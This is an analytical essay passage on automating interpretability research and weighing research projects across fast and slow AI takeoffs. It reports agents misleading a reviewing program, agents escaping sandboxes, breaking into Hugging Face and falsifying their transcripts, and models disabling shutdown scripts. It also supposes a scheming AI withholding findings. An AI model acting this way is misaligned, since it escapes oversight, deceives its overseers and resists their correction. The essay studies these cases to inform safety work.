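This judging may also take longer as agents produce more work. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) calls the field "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments run entirely on computers and their findings are causally testable. But Tan reports that during 2025 the bottleneck moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing their work and trusting it. A developer could nominally reach 95% by letting AI do nearly all the judging, but whether that counts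 as progress depends on how often the AI judges wrongly.

### Research that has to happen in order

Amdahl's law treats an hour of work as the same wherever it falls in a project. But in 2022 Nate Soares distinguished research that many people can do in parallel from research that needs years in sequence because each idea builds on the last. A million AI researchers would help enormously with parallel research but much less with sequential research.

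Interpretability research includes both parallel and sequential work. Labelling features can be done almost entirely in parallel, and Haklay and colleagues' agent could study each part of a circuit separately. The rounds of repair are sequential, because nobody can test a repair on the next model until that model exists. Developing new ways to decompose networks is probably sequential too, since researchers have to use a method for a while to learn what is wrong with it. A fast takeoff with abundant AI labour would therefore favour applying existing methods very widely, and ambitious interpretability would gain less.

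Capability research faces the same limit. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them over several rounds. In AI research, parts of an experiment have to wait for earlier parts to finish, and a large workforce has to avoid duplicating work. Trammell concludes that automated research might accelerate less than standard models predict, or in some cases not keep accelerating.

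If waiting for training runs slowed the software feedback loop, AI systems could do a lot of interpretability research in the meantime. Training a new model can take weeks, but many interpretability experiments only run an existing model, which takes seconds or minutes.

Copies of one AI are easy to coordinate, since they start with identical knowledge and can share code and results instantly. But they also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A thousand copies of an interpretability agent might likewise all overlook the same explanation.

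### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The best evidence of what AI can do when results are easy to judge with a benchmark comes from a study of alignment training, not interpretability. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), an Anthropic fellowship project, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks.

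Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

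The program combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed completely on one benchmark scored zero overall. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers held out one more benchmark for each failure.

In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never worked on, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise, much like probes trained on one kind of lie.

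Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the agents passed the human ideas after 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The comparison therefore shows that the agents could try far more ideas, at about $4 an hour instead of $150, but not that they were better researchers.

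Giving agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had retrained the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 were among the methods the study reported.

The main limitation is that every failure already had good benchmarks. The results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, according to another version of the paper, more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Even measurable gains can disappear in production, as they did in an earlier Anthropic study where nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed a human team at getting a strong model to learn from a weaker teacher (The Decoder, *Claude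 beat human researchers on an alignment task*).

### Giving interpretability a score

Interpretability would be much easier to automate if a computer could score the results. *Prospects for alignment automation* proposes a method in which one AI studies a model and develops a general way of analysing it. A second AI then uses this analysis to answer questions about the model that are new to the first AI, such as whether a given jailbreak will work on other requests. A computer can check the answers by brute force. The analysis scores highly if it makes the second AI more accurate, or lets it reach its answers with less computing power than it would need from the model's behaviour alone.

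The proposal rules out using an AI judge to decide the scores because, under heavy optimisation, the agents would learn the judge's biases instead of how the network works. Its author guesses that about 25 different tasks would be enough.

The author also estimated that an AI would need to handle tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours to automate open-ended interpretability research, and expected AI to reach that level between 2027 and 2030. If AI's time horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 40 hours around January 2027 and 1,000 hours around June 2028. Those dates fall early in the forecast range, although real research could take longer to automate than METR's tasks suggest.

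The author puts the chance of a full account of the network at only 5%, and the chance that improved black-box methods beat interpretability on every task at 15%. The most likely outcome, at 35%, is an analysis that explains a lot but leaves a sizeable part of the model's performance unexplained. Such an analysis might help distinguish deliberate underperformance from honest failure, because both involve what the model is able to do. It might be much less useful for finding a long-term plan, since the training tasks would all be short. The parts of interpretability that are easiest to score may therefore not be the ones that matter most for safety.

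### Explanations that are plausible and wrong

Haklay and colleagues found several problems with testing an AI's explanations by checking whether they agree with those of human experts. Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published circuits, and it could guess others from superficial clues. The human explanations were also sometimes doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but in 150 new examples it gave that word the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that repeated the published description would still have scored well.

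The explaining model may also share the flaw it is looking for. Suppose training has taught a model to treat flattery as ordinary politeness. A copy of that model may examine the activity behind a flattering answer, label it "politeness" and find nothing wrong. This would be an honest mistake, and asking more copies won't help because they share the same flaw. The problem affects activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, which start as copies of the model they describe.

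*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) extends this worry to alignment research as a whole. The worry applies even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage anything, because some tasks have no clear criteria for success and people systematically misjudge them. One such task is deciding how much a probe's result on a model organism reveals about a real model. Another is combining many pieces of evidence into one estimate of how likely the next model is to be dangerous.

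Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch. Training rewards AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss. AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

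Combining evidence from many papers can mislead even if each result is sound. Suppose ten AI-written papers each find no sign of scheming, using methods that would each miss it in a scheming model 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false in a way that makes them all miss scheming, the chance is at least 10%. A fast takeoff could easily produce thousands more papers that rely on the same assumption, but they would not bring that chance below 10%.

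In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't depend on this, because a wrong assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices. Their argument seems too strong for a slow takeoff, where researchers can learn from models that are only weakly dangerous. It is much more convincing for a fast takeoff, where each generation of AI might help certify the next within weeks.

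Carlsmith is more hopeful because some research is easier to check than the rest. In the easiest cases, people can just see whether a number went up. In "normal science", they can test predictions and repeat experiments. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, and their record at this is poor. Interpretability covers the whole range. Finding a feature that separates two kinds of text is close to the easy end, and explaining a circuit is normal science. Deciding whether a model is safe because a scan finds nothing wrong is at least partly conceptual.

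Carlsmith proposes automating the checkable research first and using it to improve the methods for checking everything else. AI systems would then produce interpretability research that helps people decide whether to trust those systems. Other sciences also need AI systems that do reliable research, so companies would have a commercial reason to solve many of the same problems. Carlsmith accepts that this help could come too late if AI learns to do capability research long before it learns to do other sciences.

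A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* pointed out that people can usually check an AI's claim that an analysis has missed something, but can't check its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that without scheming, this is much like the problem of getting good suggestions from AI in any field. But safety audits often depend on the conclusion that nothing is missing.

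Interpretability research done by AI systems is harder to check if those systems are scheming. An AI with aims of its own might do excellent work on most models but withhold what it found about its successor. People would then need checks that work when the AI is trying to evade them, and even good checks on the research it submitted wouldn't reveal the findings it withheld.

### Checking the explainers

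The most practical remedy is to give AI researchers problems whose answers people already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after an agent's training data ends, so that the agent can't have memorised the result. They also suggest having non-experts supervise the agent on tasks that only experts can judge, then using the experts' verdicts to measure how often the non-experts were fooled. For audits, developers could similarly plant model organisms among the real models that an agent examines and count how many it misses, provided the agent can't tell which ones are planted.

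People can also have an agent predict an experiment's result before running it. If its explanation is right, the agent should be able to predict how changing a component will alter the output. Haklay and colleagues propose a related check that needs no human answers. If two components do the same job, swapping one for the other should make little difference. Checks like these catch explanations that don't match how the network behaves, but they are less useful when people draw the wrong conclusion about safety from an accurate explanation.

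*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, argues that a good explanation should help people notice an AI's mistakes rather than try to convince them. Its example is a doctor given an AI diagnosis. Developers could test whether explanations do this by planting errors in some of them and seeing whether reviewers find them. Bowkis and colleagues recommend a similar test for whole bodies of research, in which one team has an AI hide mistakes and another team tries to catch them with AI help.

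Another option is to use a weaker model that people have good reason to trust, perhaps because it is too limited to carry out a long deception or because researchers have studied it for longer. If it came from a different developer, it would also be less likely to share the newer model's flaws. Chen and colleagues tried something similar when they had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, close to the 72% scored by the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

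That is encouraging, but the two models were almost equally capable and came from the same company, so the weaker one was hardly an independent check. A much weaker explainer may not understand what it examines, just as the small models in Hopkins and colleagues' study could barely recognise lies. In a fast takeoff, the capability gap between the explainer and the newest model would also widen quickly, because the newest model's time horizon could grow tenfold in the three months researchers might need to establish that an explainer can be trusted.

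## What research done now is worth in each scenario

Researchers choosing a project in late 2026 don't know which kind of takeoff they are preparing for. A project that would be very useful in a takeoff lasting years might contribute nothing to one lasting four months. A simple sum shows what they have to weigh:

value of a project = sum over scenarios of *P* × *L* × *D*

*P* is the probability of the scenario, and *L* is how much an adequate interpretability tool would reduce the risk of catastrophe in it. *D* is how much the project raises the chance of having such a tool in time, given what other people and AI systems will do later. Suppose a fast takeoff has a probability of 40%, an adequate tool would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and the project raises the chance of having it in time by 3 percentage points. The fast scenario then adds 0.4 × 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.0024 to the project's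 value, which is a risk reduction of about a quarter of a percentage point.

*P* depends on the forecasts of takeoff speed discussed earlier. *D* and *L* are harder to estimate, and people who agree about *P* often disagree about both.

### What others will do anyway

It is easy to overestimate *D*, because a successful project changes nothing if someone else would have built the same tool in time. Let *q* be the chance that others would build it, and *s* the chance that the project succeeds when they don't. Then

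*D* = (1 − *q*) × *s*

If *s* is 10%, the project adds 8 points when *q* is 20% but only 2 points when *q* is 80%.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that takeoff speed largely determines how much alignment research other people will do. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about it do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems show up first in AI products that can't cause a catastrophe, and companies work on them for commercial reasons. Today's researchers are then collaborating with a much larger group of future researchers, and should look for the problems that group will neglect. Shlegeris had come to think that companies would use simple versions of several proposed alignment methods on their own. For example, they would obviously use existing AI systems to help judge the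 answers of new ones.

On this view, *q* in a slow takeoff is high for tools that fix faults customers notice. A company has a strong reason to find out why its model answers English questions in Russian, but less reason to look for sabotage by a model that everyone is happy with.

One commenter thought this gap would be large because companies train their systems until problems stop being visible. The problems that remain are hidden, so the risk might look no more obvious in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. Shlegeris replied that many people had noticed what was wrong with Facebook's newsfeed and would notice similar flaws in AI systems they used every day. The commenter answered that Facebook fixes what its users complain about, which leaves the flaws that nobody recognises. The record since then is mixed. Anthropic looked for a hidden problem when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness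 of being tested, but the model's output had already included suspicions of being tested in most of the tests, so the episode is weaker evidence that companies will search for problems that show no visible signs.

Another reply was that early work matters even if takeoff is certain to be slow, because it can influence which technology gets built. Developers can favour a safer route to advanced AI only if someone works out which route is safer long before they commit to one. If current methods could never produce safe AI, it would be far better to learn this now than in five years. The same commenter added that safety research might need one year more than takeoff lasts, however long that is, and that extra researchers can't always make up for the missing time. Safety practices also take time to spread to every developer who needs them.

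This reply is convincing for interpretability, because design choices affect how easily people can read a model. A study showing that monitors fail on models that reason in vectors might persuade developers to keep their models reasoning in text, but only if it appears before they have built their best systems to reason in vectors. Companies may be willing to do most of the later work on monitors and still choose a design that is hard to read. So research on which designs stay readable can have a high *D* in a slow takeoff, even though *q* is high for the tools themselves.

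### Early work and uncertain deadlines

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the general considerations in a 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risk. The main reason to wait is that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell which work will help, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. But changing a field's direction, training people and attracting new ones all matter more the sooner they happen. Research with what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that its steps have to happen in order, also needs an early start.

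Ord thought it quite plausible that nearsightedness made early work on specific research worth less than a tenth as much as later work, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as later work. But Ord was writing when surveyed experts put human-level AI around 2040, at least 25 years away. By late 2026 researchers could study models that may closely resemble the first dangerous ones, so nearsightedness reduces the value of work on specific tools much less. Serial depth now matters more. Ord was least sure of this factor because examples from business suggested that staged work needs a head start of a couple of years at most. If takeoff lasts only months, though, work that needs even a two-year head start has to begin before takeoff does.

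Ord later added another reason for early work, which came from Owen Cotton-Barratt. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, starts from problems so poorly understood that the effort needed to solve them could vary by several factors of ten. For such problems, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same chance of success. If *x* is the total effort that people will put in before the deadline, then

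chance of success ≈ *a* + *b* ln *x*

value of one more unit of effort ≈ *b* / *x*

Suppose interpretability gets 500 researcher-years before a fast takeoff ends and 5,000 before a slow one ends. An extra researcher-year then raises the chance of success ten times as much in the fast case. Researchers should therefore put more effort into preparing for a fast takeoff than its probability alone would justify.

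Cotton-Barratt applied this to two problems: making AI safe if it arrives within 20 years, and making it safe if it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the inputs, and the median estimates gave

value of "soon" work ÷ value of "later" work = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Here 0.22 is how likely the early arrival is relative to the late one, 1.5 reflects how much better people can aim work at the near future, and 10 is how many times as much total effort the later problem will receive. In a different model, work done now attracts more work, which keeps growing until the deadline, so the amount of past work on each problem matters instead of the eventual total. With a median ratio of 3, "early" work is worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as "later" work, which makes "later" work about 1.5 times as valuable.

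Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and concluded that neither kind of work is worth vastly more than the other. That caution is justified, because the first model gives a ratio of 0.12 with everyone's lowest estimates and 153 with everyone's highest.

The reasoning about timelines also applies to takeoff speed, since a fast takeoff leaves people less time to work. But AI systems could do years of interpretability research in that time, so total effort might be nearly as large as in a slow takeoff. The tenfold advantage in the example would then mostly disappear. It would remain for work that AI can't speed up, such as research that has to happen in sequence and judgements that people don't yet trust AI to make. Preparing for a fast takeoff therefore makes the most sense for those kinds of work.

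### Where an adequate tool would do the most good

*L* is the risk without an adequate tool multiplied by the share of that risk the tool would remove. The risk is probably higher in a fast takeoff, but the share may be lower, because a correct warning is useless to a developer who has no time to act on it or who expects to lose a race by stopping. Whether *L* is higher or lower in a fast takeoff depends on which effect is bigger.

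Most published arguments about this compare short and long timelines instead of fast and slow takeoffs. They are still relevant, because many of the people making them expect short timelines to bring faster takeoffs. They use "leverage" to mean the good that a given effort would do if a scenario came about, and the term covers both *L* and *D*.

The usual argument for focusing on short timelines is that fewer people will have worked on the problem and the risk is higher. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts both points. It attributes the higher risk partly to takeoff speed, because weaker, trusted models are less able to supervise stronger ones when ability rises quickly. But today's models learn from human text, which may make them unusually easy to align, and dangerous systems are more likely to be models like these if timelines are short.

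The note's main objection is about how valuable the future would be if people avoid an AI takeover. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It roughly estimates that a future without takeover would be 30–50% more valuable with the 2035 date than with the 2027 one, mainly because very early automation makes it more likely that a few people seize most of the power. If the difference is 50%, lowering takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as lowering it by 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

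Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately probably have enough extra influence in the early scenario to make up for this. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and a slower takeoff would let them pay for large numbers of AI researchers that people can safely control. The estimates behind the 30–50% are guesses about politics and values over a century, so they can't support a precise discount, but they do show that a higher risk alone doesn't settle where effort should go.

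In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argues that people should prepare for a range of arrival dates because nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Ord's median estimate is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. Ord sees about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. After also accounting for AI safety being more neglected now than it will be later, Ord guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years should still choose it about half the time. Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while AI safety specialists may do too little to prepare for a late one.

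One reader of the essay estimated a roughly 50% chance that AI fully automates AI research within five years. That is a different milestone, but a five-year project that has to finish before it would keep only about half its value. The reader also thought that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if timelines turn out to be long, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if they turn out to be short. This seems right for many interpretability tools. A probe that works on a model nobody has studied would also be useful to people with years to study it, but a theory that is half finished when takeoff begins may not help anyone. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agreed that short-timeline work is more concrete and more neglected, but still favoured a balanced portfolio.

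The field can have a balanced portfolio without every researcher dividing their time. Someone with two years of experience on probes and someone who has just started a doctorate in mathematics have different values of *D* for the same project, and each should probably work on what they are best placed to do.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the parts of the sum interact. Suppose a slow takeoff has a probability of 60% and a fast one 40%. In the slow case, the risk without an adequate tool is 20% and the tool removes half of it, so *L* is 0.10. In the fast case, the risk without the tool is 40% and the tool again removes half, so *L* is 0.20.

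A team can choose one of three projects that cost the same. It could improve current tools, which companies will also do if takeoff is slow. It could work on a theory of how networks compute, which would take too long to help in a fast takeoff. Or it could build test sets of problems with known answers, which show whether AIs doing interpretability research can be trusted.

| Project | Added chance of an adequate tool, slow | Added chance, fast | Value if *L* is 0.20 in a fast takeoff | Value if *L* is 0.05 in a fast takeoff |
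|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving current tools | 2 points | 3 points | 0.0036 | 0.0018 |
| Long-term theory | 4 points | 0 points | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| Test sets for automated research | 3 points | 5 points | 0.0058 | 0.0028 |

For current tools, the slow case contributes 0.6 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0012 and the fast case contributes 0.4 × 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.0024. The fast case therefore accounts for two-thirds of the project's value, even though it is less likely.

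The last column assumes that racing developers ignore most warnings, so the tool removes only an eighth of the risk in a fast takeoff. Theory is then worth more than improving current tools, even though the projects themselves haven't changed. The two are worth the same when *L* is 0.10 in both scenarios. Forethought's discount would not reverse the original order. If the future after a fast takeoff were worth a third less, the values would be 0.0028, 0.0024 and 0.0045.

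The ranking also depends on the probability of a fast takeoff. With *L* at its original values, theory ranks above improving current tools only if that probability is below 25%, and above the test sets only if it is below about 9%. So people who think a fast takeoff is very unlikely can reasonably favour theory even if they agree with all the other assumptions.

Test sets are worth more than improving current tools whatever the probabilities and risks, because the example gives them the larger effect in both scenarios. This ranking depends entirely on the guesses for *D*, and it assumes that both projects need the same number of people. If the test sets took twice as many people, their value per person would halve, to the equivalent of 0.0029, and improving current tools would be worth more per person.

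The zero for theory in a fast takeoff is the most questionable score. AI systems might finish a theory that people had started, which would make the early work useful. Theory work would need to add 1.5 points in the fast case to match current tools, and 4.25 to match the test sets. A gain of 1.5 is possible, but it depends on AI being able to do research that requires many successive steps and is hard to check, the kind of research where AI's help is most doubtful.

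### When understanding models makes them more capable

The sum so far leaves out a cost. Interpretability research might help developers build more capable AI, which would bring takeoff forward or shorten the window. Writing *C* for the resulting increase in risk in each scenario, the value becomes

value of a project = sum over scenarios of *P* × (*L* × *D* − *C*)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that improving current tools speeds up capability research enough to lower the chance of having an adequate tool by 1 point in a slow takeoff and 2 points in a fast one. This subtracts 0.0006 and 0.0016 respectively from the project's value, reducing it from 0.0036 to 0.0014. Theory would then rank higher, unless it had a similar effect. Any harm to other safety work would reduce the project's value further.

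In 2023 Nate Soares argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that the risk of this research advancing AI's abilities would grow as the field succeeds. He supported the research and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve those abilities. But he thought research good enough to prevent a catastrophe would probably produce such insights along the way, so at some point researchers might have to share results only within a trusted network. He thought it much more important to stop publishing research aimed directly at capabilities.

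A reader replied that interpretability improves like any other technology, through thousands of small changes by people who use it, so secrecy would do a lot of harm. This reader would accept AI arriving six months sooner if every developer could then easily look inside their models. That might be a good trade in a slow takeoff, but a fast takeoff might last only four months in total. The value of the trade therefore depends heavily on whether the six months are lost before takeoff or during the takeoff itself.

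The best-documented case began with induction heads, parts of a language model that Anthropic's researchers had identified. When a word recurs, induction heads find its earlier appearance and copy what followed. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) turned this behavior into a test for state space models, an alternative to the usual Transformer design. A Transformer uses attention, which compares every word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models instead carry a running summary forward, and their computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but they were worse at language.

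In the test, a model reads a string of symbols containing a special marker. When the marker appears again, the model has to recall the symbol that followed it the first time. Existing state space models did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models couldn't remember what came after an event or compare distant parts of a text, so they designed a new layer called H3 to do both.

| Design | Score on the induction test | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) |
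|---|---|---|
| S4D, an earlier state space model | 35.6% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, another earlier one | 6.8% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not reported | 19.6 |

On its own, H3 closed most of the gap with the Transformer, so the test had identified something important. The hybrids suggest that the test contributed less, because adding two attention layers to the older Gated State Spaces design, which had failed the test, worked nearly as well as adding them to H3. Most of the H3 hybrid's advantage over the older designs therefore came from combining attention with state space layers, which didn't require the research on induction heads.

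The case looks more worrying now than it did in 2023, when some readers dismissed it because ideas inspired by interpretability had rarely survived in the largest models. *Mamba* (2023) introduced a later state space design, reused the induction test and compared the design with H3. After training on strings of 256 symbols, Mamba solved the task perfectly on strings of up to about a million. Tri Dao, who worked on H3, also co-developed the next version, Mamba-2. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models rely mainly on Mamba-2 layers and keep only a few attention layers. The largest has 550 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that it produces text five times as fast as other leading open models with similar accuracy.

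A fivefold gain in speed is more than two doublings of software performance, the quantity that drives the software feedback loop. But several other design choices contributed to the gain, and none of these papers measures how much the induction test added. Mamba's developers might have found the same weakness some other way. The case shows that interpretability can guide capability research, and suggests that its influence can last. It doesn't show that AI would be noticeably less advanced without interpretability.

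Developers also have newer ways to use interpretability findings. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes early successes in using a model's attention patterns to decide which steps to reward in reinforcement learning. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly use their findings to edit and steer models as well as explain them. One reader of Soares's essay suggested that such uses could grow as models become more expensive to train, because developers can then afford less trial and error and have more to gain from understanding what they build.

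The size of *C* depends on what others will do, just as *D* does. If capability researchers would soon have made the same discovery, publishing it does little harm. A single interpretability paper adds little to an enormous commercial effort, so the invented penalty above is almost certainly too large for most projects. The exceptions would be rare discoveries that explain a general weakness and suggest how to fix it. Keeping these private may only delay the problem if AI researchers rediscover them during takeoff, when lost months do the most damage.

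Some researchers conclude that the field should study narrow questions about a model's aims, because general accounts of how models work help capability research more. A method for detecting deception does seem less useful for making a model smarter than an account of how it reasons. But narrow projects can miss dangers that nobody has thought to look for and that broad understanding would reveal. Test sets for automated research also carry a risk, because developers could train AI systems on them. Training on a good collection of interpretability problems could make these systems better at research in general, and a company might then use them for capability research.

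Even a project with no such side effects takes people's time, an opportunity cost that *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists among interpretability's risks. Researchers can use the sum to rank interpretability projects, but those who could do equally good work on black-box monitoring or security should calculate it for those options too.

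## Which interpretability projects short timelines favour

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, hoping to get a readable version of whatever a model computes. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had dropped full reverse-engineering as its main goal. Its projects now start from an intermediate goal on the way to safe AGI, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. The team then picks a proxy task that it can measure on a current model and that should track progress towards that goal. In this example, the proxy task would be to stop a current model that already behaves differently in tests from doing so, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

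Timing was part of the reason. The team is unsure when AGI will arrive, but it takes the chance of AGI within 2 to 5 years (by the end of 2030 at the latest) seriously enough to favour work that would be useful by then. It considers an early arrival the most important case to influence, and one of the easiest to study, because today's models would then be better stand-ins for the dangerous ones. The team also thinks that, even if AGI is 20 years away, researchers who regularly test whether their ideas work will make more progress for the same effort. It considers either argument enough to support much of its approach.

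Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into components. It now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about present needs. Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, real incidents need explaining, and developers need to know how training will shape later models. The team still pursues its long-term agenda as basic science of how models think and generalise, but no longer only at the level of small components.

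At the current pace, models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, so they would grow about threefold in 6 months and 32-fold in 18. Even work aimed at the later part of Anthropic's "medium term" therefore needs results that carry over to much more capable models.

The table compares six kinds of project, and its entries are judgements. The last two columns matter most to someone who expects takeoff within a few years.

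| Project | When it pays off | Needs the newest models? | Could AI take it over later? | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors that read internal activity | Within months | Yes, to fit and run them | Mostly | Useful, and improves with each model | Useful if already running |
| Root-cause investigation | Within weeks of an incident | Yes | Partly | Very useful | Time for only a few cases |
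| How training generalises | One to several years | Not at first | Experiments yes, conclusions partly | Very useful | Useful if the lessons exist beforehand |
| Full decomposition | Perhaps ten years or more | Not at first | Perhaps, with reliable scores | Possible with AI labour | Unlikely to be ready |
| Networks built to be readable | When a developer adopts one | Not at first | Partly | Useful if adopted early | Too late to switch |
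| Test sets and infrastructure | Within months, but mostly during takeoff | To stay realistic | Partly | Useful | Very useful |

### Monitors and investigations

A monitor is useful as soon as a developer switches it on. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that already uses activation probes as its first layer. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese account of Lindsey's post, reports that Anthropic does not yet trust white-box monitoring as its main defence but finds that it can catch problems that text monitors miss.

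Developers have to refit probes for each new model. They can do this by hand in a slow takeoff, but if a new model arrives every two weeks, refitting has to be automatic. That takes software to store activations, retrain the probes, check them on known cases and alert someone with the authority to stop the model. Most of this software doesn't depend on the details of the model, so developers can and should build it before takeoff, while they still have months to work on it.

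Getting a monitor running can matter more than improving it. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's finding that a text monitor it deployed only after the incident would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

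METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts with which to investigate the breach. The agents had looked for ways to edit their own transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of those it evaluated. Nobody could ask the main model involved new questions, because even OpenAI's researchers had no access to it. Henry adds that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability.

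White-box tools don't help with a model that investigators can't run. Developers could avoid this problem by keeping a working copy of every model they use internally and saving activations from the riskiest runs. This costs little compared with training a model, and it is more valuable the faster takeoff is, because a developer may have replaced the model before an investigation starts.

Access matters more than any particular technique. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems on a computer and had information that it would be switched off before it could finish them. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested confusion about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When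 they changed the prompt to give shutdown priority over everything else, the model always complied. The team ended its investigation there, without using any white-box tools.

Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. DeepMind's team suspected that models trained for coding might treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but it couldn't investigate because the models were closed. In a slow takeoff, companies have time to arrange access to closed models for each other or for independent researchers, but in a fast one, only people who already have access are likely to contribute.

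AI systems could take over much of this work. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents that used natural language autoencoders outperformed the baselines at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which had greatly helped the human auditors in Anthropic's 2025 exercise. Activation oracles have given agents no clear gain, so the choice of tool probably matters. Sina also reports early progress at Anthropic in using agents to find the components behind alignment problems.

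Even with agents, a four-month takeoff allows only a few investigations one after another. If investigators find a cause in the third month, the developer can correct only the models it trains in the fourth. In a takeoff lasting years, the same discovery could improve several generations of models.

### How training generalises

Monitors and investigations examine a model after it has been trained. A developer who understood how training generalises could prevent some problems beforehand, and that understanding might apply to every model in a takeoff. Anthropic has practical reasons to want this understanding, since Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and may change a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts.

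In a project that DeepMind's team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked on a common problem, which is that training data can contain a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in training. They built a hard version in which every training example contained the cue, and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they succeeded by finding the directions in the model's activations that represented the unwanted concept and removing them during training. This could prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely.

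The method is attractive for a fast takeoff because developers can add it to a training process they already use. But they have to know which concept to remove, and the most worrying thing a new model learns may be something they haven't thought of.

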